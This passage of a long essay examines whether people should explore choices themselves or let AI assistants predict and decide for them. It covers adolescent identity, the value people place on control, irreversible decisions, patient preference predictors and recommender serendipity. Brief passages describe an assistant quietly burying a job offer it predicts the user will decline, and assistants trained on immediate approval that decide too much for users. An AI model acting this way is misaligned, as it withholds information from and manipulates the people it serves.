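Most of these studies offer little evidence about young people who can't afford to explore. In the Dutch diary study, 87.9% of participants came from families of medium to high social status. If Nell's parents are well off, a week at a newspaper costs her a few bus fares. If her family needs the £150 a week she earns in a shop, she also loses that week's pay, and a year on the wrong course could leave her in debt. A fairly good prediction is worth more to her in that case because she can afford fewer trials. Weller and colleagues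 cite research suggesting that adolescents under economic pressure may even cope better if they don't engage much with questions of identity.

Doubt may also be harder on people who have few alternatives. De Lise and colleagues describe a six-country comparison in which reconsidering commitments was more strongly linked to anxiety where adolescents tend to see fewer options, as in Kenya and the Philippines. Commitment seemed to protect adolescents more from anxiety in countries where they tend to see many options, such as Italy and the Netherlands. Among De Lise's own participants, commitment to education had a larger estimated effect on later happiness and life satisfaction for students with a migrant background than for other students (0.21 against 0.05 standard deviations). An adviser who unsettles a firm plan may therefore put more at risk for some students.

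Becoming more independent of her parents is not always good for a young person. In *Autonomy and identity*, Ruiz and Yabut (2024) surveyed 454 Filipino adolescents aged 15 to 19. Those who were more emotionally independent of their parents had lower well-being, unless they also had strong commitments. Independence may not be the cause, since unhappy adolescents may withdraw from their parents. Still, the result gives an adviser no reason to encourage a teenager to break with her family's plans just to become more independent.

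An inherited commitment can also be better informed than it looks. If Nell has helped in her mother's pharmacy since she was 12, she has seen the angry customers and the paperwork, and she knows more about the job than a week's trial would teach her. But she can't know yet whether she would like another job more.

### What AI advice might change

ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of US adolescents used interactive AI. If Nell asks an assistant about careers and gets one confident answer, she might commit too early. She might also ask it things she would be embarrassed to ask her mother, or use it to find a vet who takes students. Or she could ruminate, spending every evening comparing the same three courses with an assistant that always responds. All three seem plausible, and researchers know little about how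 common any of them is.

Maheux and Maes synthesize research from several fields on how chatbots could affect adolescent development in *Coming of Age With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to RESIC's summary, *New article publication by Chelly Maes* (2026), they think chatbots may support identity exploration in some contexts, but could also displace experiences that adolescents need and compromise their development of identity and purpose. The article doesn't report a new experiment, and they call for studies that follow young people over time.

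*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests why developers might miss the problem. People feel confident and validated soon after using AI to explore who they are, so a system trained on their immediate reactions learns to produce more of those feelings, whether or not people understand themselves better in the long run. Nell might give a thumbs up to "you were born to be a journalist" and regret it two years into the degree. This effect, too, has been argued for but not measured.

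There is some direct evidence that young people use chatbots for such decisions. Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed 16 people in Norway aged 20 to 25. The interviewees asked ChatGPT about matters such as holiday destinations, study programmes and which party to vote for. One pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns in it made sense.

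Kvietkute and Ness distinguish between consulting a chatbot and outsourcing a decision to it. Many participants asked for arguments and then decided for themselves, but one admitted, "Sometimes I just do what it says". Most fell in between. Participants were often sceptical, and one noticed that ChatGPT looked for links "even when they might not be there". Kvietkute and Ness worry that consulting could turn into outsourcing through habit, but they interviewed people at only one point in time, so they couldn't observe such a change. They also recruited only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflective or emotionally meaningful purposes, through posters on a university campus, so the interviews can't show how common these behaviours are.

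*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self. In 62 of them, researchers raised risks to identity, authorship or how people see themselves. Many of these risks come from the papers' discussion sections, where researchers speculate about what their results could mean, so the count shows how widespread the concern is rather than how often the harm occurs.

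The most relevant data in the review come from a study of US adolescents writing college application essays. Essays written with a language model were less personally meaningful and represented the students less well than essays they wrote alone. The students still thought the AI essays were higher quality, which lowered their confidence in their own abilities. Another study found that young adults often turned to AI when it was hard to work with other people on this kind of writing. The researchers warned that this could displace valuable conversations with friends and family, but thought AI might also help students explore themselves more deeply. A student who has to explain why she wants to study medicine may find out that she doesn't want to, and she could miss this if an assistant supplies the reasons for her.

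These studies are about writing, and a worse essay is not a foreclosed identity. Other recent work comes close to the question without answering it:

- Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, measured identity among 153 Chinese middle school students, but to see whether it predicted their trust in chatbots. They didn't test whether chatbots affected identity.
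- *Career-related psychological cognitions and career exploration behavior among Chinese college students* found that students who were more confident about their careers explored more and used generative AI very slightly more. It can't show whether AI leads students to explore more or less.
- *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* deals with AI-made pictures of oneself and how clearly people can say who they are, which is different from whether they explored before committing.

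The claim that AI causes foreclosure rests on theory, and nobody seems to have measured the effect yet. Researchers could test it by giving some 16-year-olds an assistant that recommends a single career, others an assistant that suggests several and arranges visits, and the rest no assistant. They could then record what each group tried, what they committed to and how satisfied they were several years later. They would need to ask about past as well as present exploration, or they would misclassify people who had finished exploring as foreclosed.

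### What an adviser can do

Until someone runs such a study, a human or AI adviser can at least keep a prediction from ending the search too early. If Nell's answers point to pharmacy, the adviser can suggest pharmacy along with two quite different paths, and explain what she would learn by trying each. An interest test taken at 17 can help choose those paths, but her interests may change.

The adviser should then ask for a short trial, which for Nell could be a day at the vet's in the school holidays, or an afternoon if she can't miss a shift. If she already has a firm plan, one serious look at an alternative is probably enough, and she may reasonably return to the plan. If she has been comparing the same courses for months, more options will probably make things worse. It would help her more to pick one course for now, visit it and agree on a date for deciding whether to keep it.

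Assistants should also take some care with vivid forecasts of the lives a young person might have had. *AI-Mediated Self* describes a study in which people met AI versions of themselves that had taken other paths in life, and some feared that these meetings would make them regret their choices more.

An adviser should also avoid telling a young person who she is. "You're a people person" infers a fixed trait from a few conversations, and Nell may start acting to fit it. *AI-Mediated Self* likewise cautions designers against assuming fixed traits and suggests letting a system's picture of a user change over time. An adviser could instead point out that Nell talked mostly about the pet owners after her day at the vet's, and ask what she makes of that.

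## Choosing for oneself or handing the choice over

Suppose the newcomer lets her assistant pick her evening classes for a term. To find out whether this was a good idea, a researcher could ask how much she would have paid to pick them herself, how much she liked the classes she got, or how she was doing a year later. These are different questions, because she might pay to keep a choice she then regrets, or be happy with a class that does her no lasting good.

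### What people pay to keep control

It is hard to measure how much people value control for its own sake because they usually have other reasons to want it. If the newcomer insists on picking her own class, she may like deciding, or she may just think she will pick better than the assistant. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these motives.

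Pairs of people played a game about a project that could succeed or fail. One player, the principal, started with the right to make the decisions and could hand it to the other, the agent. Whoever held that right chose how much effort to put in and which of two versions of the project to pursue, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. An effort of 40 gave the project a 40% chance of success, and more effort cost more.

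Both players committed to their choices before they knew whose would count. The principal also set the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. The agent's choices counted if the agent had chosen at least that much effort, and otherwise the principal's did.

A principal who names 40 as her minimum should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it to an agent who puts in exactly 40. Each option amounts to a gamble with known prizes. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed her both gambles without mentioning the game and asked for the smallest sure payment she would take instead of each. If she cares only about the results, the two amounts should be equal. If she also values control, she will have required a better gamble before handing over the decision, so she should ask for a larger payment in place of that gamble.

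Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give an example, in points that convert to money:

| | Chance of success | She gets if it succeeds | She gets if it fails | Sure payment she would take instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the decision | 50% | 195 | 75 | 140 |
| The agent decides | 40% | 190 | 100 | 160 |

She treated these as equally good when control was at stake, but valued the second at 20 points more than the first when it wasn't. Control is therefore worth 20 points to her. Her attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it affects her answers in both parts of the experiment. Generosity or envy can't explain it either, because the gambles also paid another participant what the agent would have received.

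Across 69 principals and ten versions of the game, Bartling and colleagues found that people valued the gambles from handing over 16.7% more on average than those from keeping control. About 83% of the principals put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one. The value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. A user may therefore be reluctant to hand over a choice even to an assistant whose goals match hers exactly.

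Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan and found a difference of 13% to 25%, depending on the country and the version. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent. People might want control because they dislike having another person decide for them, or because they enjoy having power over someone, but neither motive makes sense when the agent is a program. Principals still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The researchers conclude that people mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions.

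That result suggests people would also pay to keep a choice from an AI assistant. But the program in the experiment was a poor stand-in for an assistant, because it chose its effort at random and knew nothing about the person. Ferreira and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is abstract and demands much careful reasoning. Someone who named too high a minimum by mistake would appear to value control.

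Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task. Participants previewed quiz questions, some that they would answer and some that a partner would, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then repeatedly chose between winning $20 if they got one question right and winning $20 if their partner got a different question right.

Going by their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about making money. They did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. Overconfidence can't explain this, since the comparison already uses each person's own estimates, however inflated.

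Suppose the newcomer thinks she has a 60% chance of picking a class she will enjoy and that her assistant has a 66% chance. If she picks, she is about 9% less likely to enjoy the class than if the assistant picks, so if she were like the average participant, she might well still choose for herself. If the assistant's chance were 90%, she would be a third less likely to enjoy a class she picked herself, and she would probably let the assistant choose.

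People differed widely around the average. In the 2012 working paper on the quiz experiment, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some people preferred to bet on their partner. Giving participants more information about their partner's ability did little to reduce the premium. But in a small extra group who saw the questions and never estimated any chances, people bet on themselves more often. Seeing the odds may make people less willing to pay for control, although the extra group could also have been more overconfident.

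It is also unclear whether people who pay for control lose out. Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through overconfidence is a loss, while someone who gives up money because she likes being in control gets something in return. That benefit might be brief, however, and neither experiment measured whether people were later glad they had kept control.

### Satisfaction with the result

People expect to be happier with what they get if they choose it themselves. Botti and Iyengar (2004), in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, tested this with imagined situations and laboratory choices. Choosers were more satisfied than people who had an option picked for them when the options were attractive, but less satisfied when the options were unattractive. Those who predicted their reactions beforehand had expected to be more satisfied if they chose in both cases.

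If the newcomer chooses between salsa and a good pottery class, she may enjoy her evening more because she chose it herself. But if only a tax seminar and a course on filing systems have places left, she might be happier having someone else choose for her. She could then blame the dull evening on that person or on bad luck, instead of wondering whether she should have picked the other class.

Poor sets of options are common outside the laboratory. *Choice freedom* (2022) points out that choices often come with restrictions, as when the job someone wants is on the other side of the country. Someone choosing among the remaining jobs may want to decide for herself and still be less content with the job because she chose it.

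The person's purpose also matters. In *The Locus of Choice* (2011), Simona Botti and Ann McGill found that people were more satisfied with an option they had chosen themselves when the purpose was pleasure, but not when it was practical. The newcomer might enjoy a salsa class more if she picks it herself. If she needs a first-aid certificate for work, she probably won't care who found the course. This is close to the magic-button test from the first section, since she would press the button for the certificate but perhaps not for the dancing.

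For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, while in France the doctors had. The American parents tended to express more guilt and other painful feelings, but they didn't wish they had given up the decision. The two countries' hospitals and customs differ in many ways, so the interviews alone can't show that deciding caused the extra distress. In experiments with imagined medical cases, though, people also felt worse when they had to make the decision themselves.

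So a person's wish to choose doesn't show that choosing will make her happier. Her satisfaction afterwards doesn't show who should have chosen either, because part of it may come from having made the choice. Suppose the newcomer picks a pottery class and rates it 7 out of 10, then rates a salsa class her assistant picked at 6. She might have rated salsa higher than pottery if she had picked both. An assistant that compares the two ratings could wrongly conclude that she prefers pottery.

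### How people fare after following AI advice

Few researchers have measured how people are doing some time after they get personal advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

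By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with about 65% of those who had talked about careers. When the model had information about the person, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't.

Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was slightly worse than that of people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. It may only show that people who are ready to change something tend to feel better.

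The trial shows that people's willingness to act on advice is a poor measure of how much it helps them. It doesn't show whether they would have done better working through the problem alone, since everyone talked to a chatbot. It also covers one conversation, and two or three weeks is too short to learn whether a change of career was a good idea.

### Asking an assistant for the answer

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people ask language models to settle personal questions for them. They sorted messages by whether the person asked for an answer or for help in reaching one. The newcomer's messages might look like this:

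| What she is doing | Asking for an answer | Asking for help in reaching one |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself | Why do I keep dropping out of classes? | What are common reasons people drop out of classes? |
| Judging what is right | Was it rude to leave halfway through? | How might the teacher and the other students see it? |
| Choosing | Which class should I take? | What are some ways to narrow these down? |
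| Writing | Write to the teacher and say I'm leaving. | Make this message to the teacher friendlier. |

They applied this to about 68,000 public prompts and to 140,834 messages that 52 Americans donated from their chat histories, covering December 2022 to August 2026. In the public prompts, users asked for an answer in more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding or judging something. Requests about choosing or writing were split more evenly. In the donated messages, the share in which users asked for an answer rose steadily.

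Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common way of using AI for personal questions. After seeing an analysis of their messages, 23 thought they were using AI more than they would like, 25 thought the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. One said they felt "a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do.

These donors aren't typical users. Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters, and fewer than half of those who qualified finished the study. The analysis also sorted messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and these labels may have made some people uncomfortable with habits they hadn't minded before.

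Two further datasets suggest that how much people rely on AI depends on both how they see it and how it behaves. In an experiment with 520 people, 20.0% of messages to an AI asked for an answer, compared with 11.1% of messages to what participants thought was another person. That "person" was also an AI, so its style of reply may explain part of the gap. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, the share of messages asking for an answer was 5.4% with a model that flattered them, 5.5% with one that challenged them, and 4.4% with a balanced one.

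A request for an answer is also weak evidence that someone has handed over the choice. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they had wanted before it landed. If the newcomer asks which class to take, is told pottery and feels disappointed, she has learned that she was hoping for salsa. She learns less if she books pottery without noticing how she feels. The messages can't show which usually happens, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure effects on people's autonomy or competence.

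### When people approve of handing over too much

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to rate whether each conversation could lead someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

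Only about one conversation in 1,300 was rated as having severe potential to distort the person's beliefs. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind applied to about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but to less than 1% of those about software.

These ratings measure what a conversation might lead to, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. In about one conversation in 5,600, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. Some people had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". About one conversation in 2,100 showed someone taking on a false belief. The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that they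 regret something.

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had already acted or made a judgement against their own values. But when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

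People therefore seem to approve less once they notice that something has gone wrong, which may be too late. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split when 200 people compared pairs of replies. They preferred the replies that gave an answer, but thought the others would better help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains its assistant on immediate approval could make one that decides more for its users than they would want on reflection.

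Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a harm. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go. On this view, the newcomer isn't harmed if she forgets how to search a class timetable, but she is if she loses her sense of which classes she enjoys. A single conversation would rarely reveal that loss, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

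### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 participants, though only for five days. Participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had a memory of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long survey about the person for another, and no personal information for the third.

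As the days went by, participants in all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful. Personalization made no clear difference to these changes. It also didn't affect how much people regretted what they had shared or decided, or how capable they felt of handling things in general.

People were less inclined to take a personalized model's advice on the first day, but every group became more willing to take advice over the week. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The group without personalization and the group whose model remembered them had become less comfortable asking other people. The survey group remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before.

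If this lasted, it could affect how people learn what they like. A friend who has watched the newcomer dance might notice that she enjoys it only when the music is live, which she wouldn't think to tell an assistant. But the trial had no group that went without AI, so some of the changes may come from answering the same questions every day. The researchers also chose the topics, and they took their last measurements right after the fifth conversation.

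None of these studies tested whether people who hand choices over come to know their own tastes better or worse. Cheng's records cover almost four years of what people asked, but not what they went on to enjoy. A trial could test this by having some people choose their own evening classes for a term while an assistant chooses for others. Three months after the term ends, everyone would predict how much they will enjoy several new classes picked at random, then attend and rate them.

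If the people who chose for themselves were off by 15 points out of 100 on average, and those who handed the choice over were off by 22, handing it over would have left people knowing less about what they like. The opposite could also happen. Someone who picks pottery every week learns little about whether she would like other classes, and an assistant that sent her to a different class each time might leave her a better judge of her own tastes.

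## How stakes and irreversibility change the decision

The newcomer risks little by trying salsa, because she can go back to pottery the next week. Now suppose her employer offers her a permanent post abroad. She would have to give up her job and her flat, and she couldn't get either back. The numbers are the same as in the salsa example. Her life here is worth 6 points a week to her, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that life abroad would suit her and be worth 8. Otherwise it would be worth 3.

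Without advice, she should stay, because moving is worth only 5 points a week on average. She would have tried salsa at the same odds, but only because she could quit.

Suppose an assistant predicts whether people will like living abroad and is right 80% of the time. Of 100 people in her position, it advises 44 to move, and 32 of them like it there. Moving after a favourable prediction is therefore worth about 6.6 points a week on average, so she should go. If all 100 people follow the advice, their average gain over staying is:

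0.32 × 2 − 0.12 × 3 = 0.28 points a week

In the salsa example, people with more than eight weeks left did better by trying the class whatever the assistant predicted. With the move, the prediction stays useful however many years she has ahead of her, because she can't try moving first. But the other 12 people who moved are stuck with 3 points a week for good, whereas with salsa they would have lost one evening.

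| Accuracy of the prediction | Average gain per week if everyone follows it | People per 100 stuck with 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.24 | 24 |
| 70% | 0.02 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 3 |

If the assistant is right less than about 69% of the time, she should ignore it and stay. Higher stakes raise that threshold. If a bad move were worth −10 points a week instead of 3, the assistant would have to be right more than 92% of the time. Most of the algorithms that predicted people's taste in films and jokes would not reach even the 69% threshold.

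### Keeping the choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed this problem for land that people could develop but never restore. People who leave a wilderness alone this year can still build on it once they know more about its value, but anything they learn after building comes too late to use. Economists call this advantage of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of what someone learns by putting off an irreversible commitment.

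Waiting can make sense even when moving now looks better than never moving. Suppose the newcomer has a 70% chance of liking life abroad, so moving is worth 6.5 points a week on average. If she stays ten more weeks and learns for certain whether she would like it, she gives up half a point a week, or 5 points in all. She then moves only if it suits her, and averages 7.4 points a week (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6). The extra 0.9 points a week make up for the 5 lost points in about six weeks.

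Waiting helps only if the person learns something in the meantime and the offer is still open afterwards. It can also close off an option. A woman who keeps putting off the decision about having children, for example, may become unable to have them.

She can often learn more by turning one big step into several small ones. She could visit the city for a fortnight, then ask for a six-month placement, and rent out her flat instead of giving it up. Suppose the chance that she would like living there is again 40%, and that she visits only after a favourable prediction and moves only if she likes what she sees. If her impression, like the prediction, is right 80% of the time, 2 or 3 people in 100 end up stuck, instead of 12 with the prediction alone, and the average gain rises from 0.28 to 0.44 points a week. But 14 people who would have liked living there stay at home, up from 8.

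These figures are based on the assumption that mistakes in the assistant's prediction are unrelated to mistaken impressions from the visit. If the assistant overlooks how dark the winters are, a visit in June won't correct that mistake.

A right to return would help her more than either. She could move and come back if she disliked it, which would eventually be worth 0.8 points a week on average, compared with 0.67 for a 95% accurate prediction about a move she couldn't reverse. An assistant might therefore do more good by helping her negotiate that right with her employer than by improving its forecast.

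### Four kinds of choice

A listener loses a few minutes at most on a song she dislikes, and she can easily stop it, so an assistant can choose and play music without asking. She also needs its predictions less, except to find her way through millions of tracks. The main risk is that the assistant stops playing a whole style because she skipped one song, and she never notices.

A £400 photography course costs more, and if she drops out after two weeks, she gets her evenings back but probably not the fee. A prediction can help her decide which course to try first. It is a weaker reason to give up on photography altogether, because then the prediction would never be tested. Before the assistant pays for anything, it should look for a sample lesson or a refund period.

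When other people have already found out how something is harmful, an assistant should warn the user plainly and not suggest that she try it for herself. Someone with a peanut allergy learns nothing useful by eating peanuts again. Trying something can also mislead people. The first doses of an addictive drug may feel good and make it harder to stop, and a fraudster may pay out small sums early on to win a victim's trust.

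A warning can be too broad. If a user wrongly believes she is allergic to nuts, she may avoid them for life. A test under a doctor's supervision would be better than guessing or trying nuts at home. Knowing a risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. Once she understands what alcohol does to people, she can decide for herself whether to have a glass of wine.

Parenthood and some operations, such as sterilization, are hard or impossible to undo and can change the person who chooses them. She can't try them first, so she has to rely partly on other people's experience. Looking after her nephew for a week, for example, would teach her something about tired evenings but little about having a child of her own. An assistant could tell her how many people in similar circumstances were later glad or sorry, and find some of each for her to talk to. But if its forecast is wrong, she has to live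 with the result. And because parenthood is a transformative experience, even a correct forecast that she would be content doesn't show that she should want to become that person. The assistant should probably give her this information without recommending a choice.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

The case for prediction is clearest when nobody can ask the person what she wants. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, begin with S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain was badly damaged when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want this treatment to continue. S can't try anything or choose for herself, so somebody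 else has to decide.

Where people value individual choice highly, relatives of an incapacitated patient usually have to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well 2,595 relatives and other surrogates could predict what treatment patients said they would want in imagined situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and those whom patients had picked did no better than next of kin.

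Even 68% accuracy may sound better than it is. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them could have done better by always guessing yes.

It is unclear how much talking about these wishes beforehand helps. Studies reviewed in *I Wish I Knew* suggest that such conversations mostly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without making them more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists some small studies that found a benefit, including one of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after hearing patients discuss their own values.

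According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would use the same facts about an unconscious patient to estimate what she would want. For instance, it might estimate that most young women with a background like S's would refuse further tube feeding.

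S might not be like most young women. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction from other people's answers would fail to respect her, because it ignores her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version in 2024. They would fine-tune a large language model on S's emails, health records, earlier treatment choices and, ideally, answers she had given to medical questions while she was well. This model might predict that S would want to continue. They also want it to estimate how strong and how certain her wishes are, and whether she would rather leave the decision to her family.

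Nobody had fully built and tested this version by April 2026, but simpler predictors exist. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, two of whom had criticized the personalized proposal, built some for *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three of their models predicted this better than the people's partners did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a person's choices between treatments, and it predicted the person's other choices with about 70% accuracy. In one of their experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

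These results support using a predictor alongside relatives, who predict no better and often find the responsibility very stressful. They are a weaker reason to let it decide. By the earlier calculation, 70% accuracy is barely enough for a final choice with moderate stakes, and here a mistake could mean that S dies against her wishes. If her doctors wrongly continued treatment, they could still stop later, though by then she might have had months of treatment she would have refused.

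Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They agree that a personalized predictor's accuracy has to be tested, and cite the digital twins built from interviews as a sign that it could work. That is weak support, because those twins could score well without capturing how one person differs from another, and S's family needs to know how S differs from other people.

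Nobody can check the prediction with S, either. Researchers can test a predictor on healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses, but those people might feel differently if they became ill. A patient who recovers may also have changed too much to report reliably what she would have wanted before. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that it is just as much of a problem for relatives' predictions.

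*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against the personalized predictor (P4). Roughly, if S wrote clearly about life support, her family can read what she wrote, and if she didn't, her emails and social media posts won't reveal what she wanted. The first claim seems right, but the second is less certain because S may have left hundreds of small hints that no relative has the time to find and weigh. Only a test could show whether such hints predict a patient's wishes.

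*Patient preference predictors revisited* raises a more practical worry from intensive care, arguing that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the people around the patient. For example, S might have accepted a month of tube feeding with some hope of recovery, but not ten years of it with no hope.

Most relatives like the idea of predicting what a patient would choose, provided they still make the decision themselves. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what she would have chosen. Some interviewees also feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care.

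A predictor could draft a person's advance instructions while she is still well, and she could then correct them. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion, which would avoid many of these problems. S could have corrected such a draft, and her family would have had her own answer instead of a forecast.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One of the document's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

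Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage under which the model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So if the newcomer's assistant is confident that she would take the post abroad, it can tell her so, but it shouldn't accept on her behalf.

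The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives detailed rules for actions that are hard to undo. The assistant and the user should agree in advance what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The assistant should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. The document also warns against asking too often, because people could start approving everything out of habit.

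The 2026 version still has a rule about limiting side effects, but Mowshowitz reports, with some regret, that OpenAI now lets users override it, which nobody could do before. A user could therefore tell the assistant to be less careful. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). An unofficial *Glossary* of its terms defines autonomy as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about their own lives.

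An assistant that must ask before taking irreversible actions can still make a final choice for someone by not telling them about an option. Suppose the newcomer's assistant predicts that she would turn down the post abroad, so it files the offer with her less important messages and doesn't mention it. It hasn't sent, bought or deleted anything, but she can't get the offer back once the deadline passes.

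## Building surprise into recommendations

Suppose the newcomer uses an app that lists ten evening events each week. She has clicked mostly on crafts, so the app predicts a 12% chance that she will click on any craft listing, compared with 9% for food and 5% for dance. If the app maximizes predicted clicks, it will fill all ten places with crafts, because a craft listing has the highest predicted chance of a click in every place. She can then click only on crafts, and next week's predictions will be based on even more craft clicks. The 5% estimate for dance may be far too low, but the app gets no data that could correct it.

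In *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this feedback loop for repetitive recommendations that bore people. Many designers try to break the loop by adding serendipity, meaning unexpected finds that people turn out to like.

### Serendipity, novelty, diversity and chance

A new pottery studio would be novel to the newcomer, but hardly a surprise. A page listing pottery, a curry course and salsa would be diverse, even if she already knew about all three. An event picked at random could be something that doesn't interest her, such as a tax seminar. A percussion workshop would be serendipitous if she would never have looked for it but loved it.

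In *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Smets, Michiels and colleagues (2022) stress that designers can make surprising finds more likely but can't guarantee them. The algorithm is only part of the design. In libraries, for instance, people are more likely to stumble on a book if its front cover faces out.

Researchers often score serendipity with a formula such as:

serendipity = unexpectedness × relevance

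Say the newcomer mostly watches romantic comedies. Unexpectedness measures how much a film differs from what she has watched, and relevance measures how likely she is to enjoy it, both from 0 to 1.

| Film | Unexpectedness | Relevance | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequel to a romantic comedy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Documentary about ballroom dancers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
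| Four-hour film about sheep farming | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Multiplying the two scores puts the documentary first, because a film needs some of both qualities to score well. Adding them puts the sheep film first, although she would probably hate it. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) describes a published metric that adds the two but gives relevance 70% of the weight. That metric would put the sequel first, with a score of 0.66.

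Both inputs can also be wrong. Relevance is a prediction of her taste, and unexpectedness depends on what the system has on record. If she watched dance documentaries for years on another service, this documentary won't surprise her.

### What people describe as a lucky find

Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) asked 17 frequent users of recommender systems in Belgium about valuable discoveries they had made. In *What Is Serendipity?*, they conclude that people experience a find as serendipitous when it has three qualities:

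- It is fortuitous. The person wasn't looking for it, and it was unexpected, hard to find or met a wish she didn't know she had.
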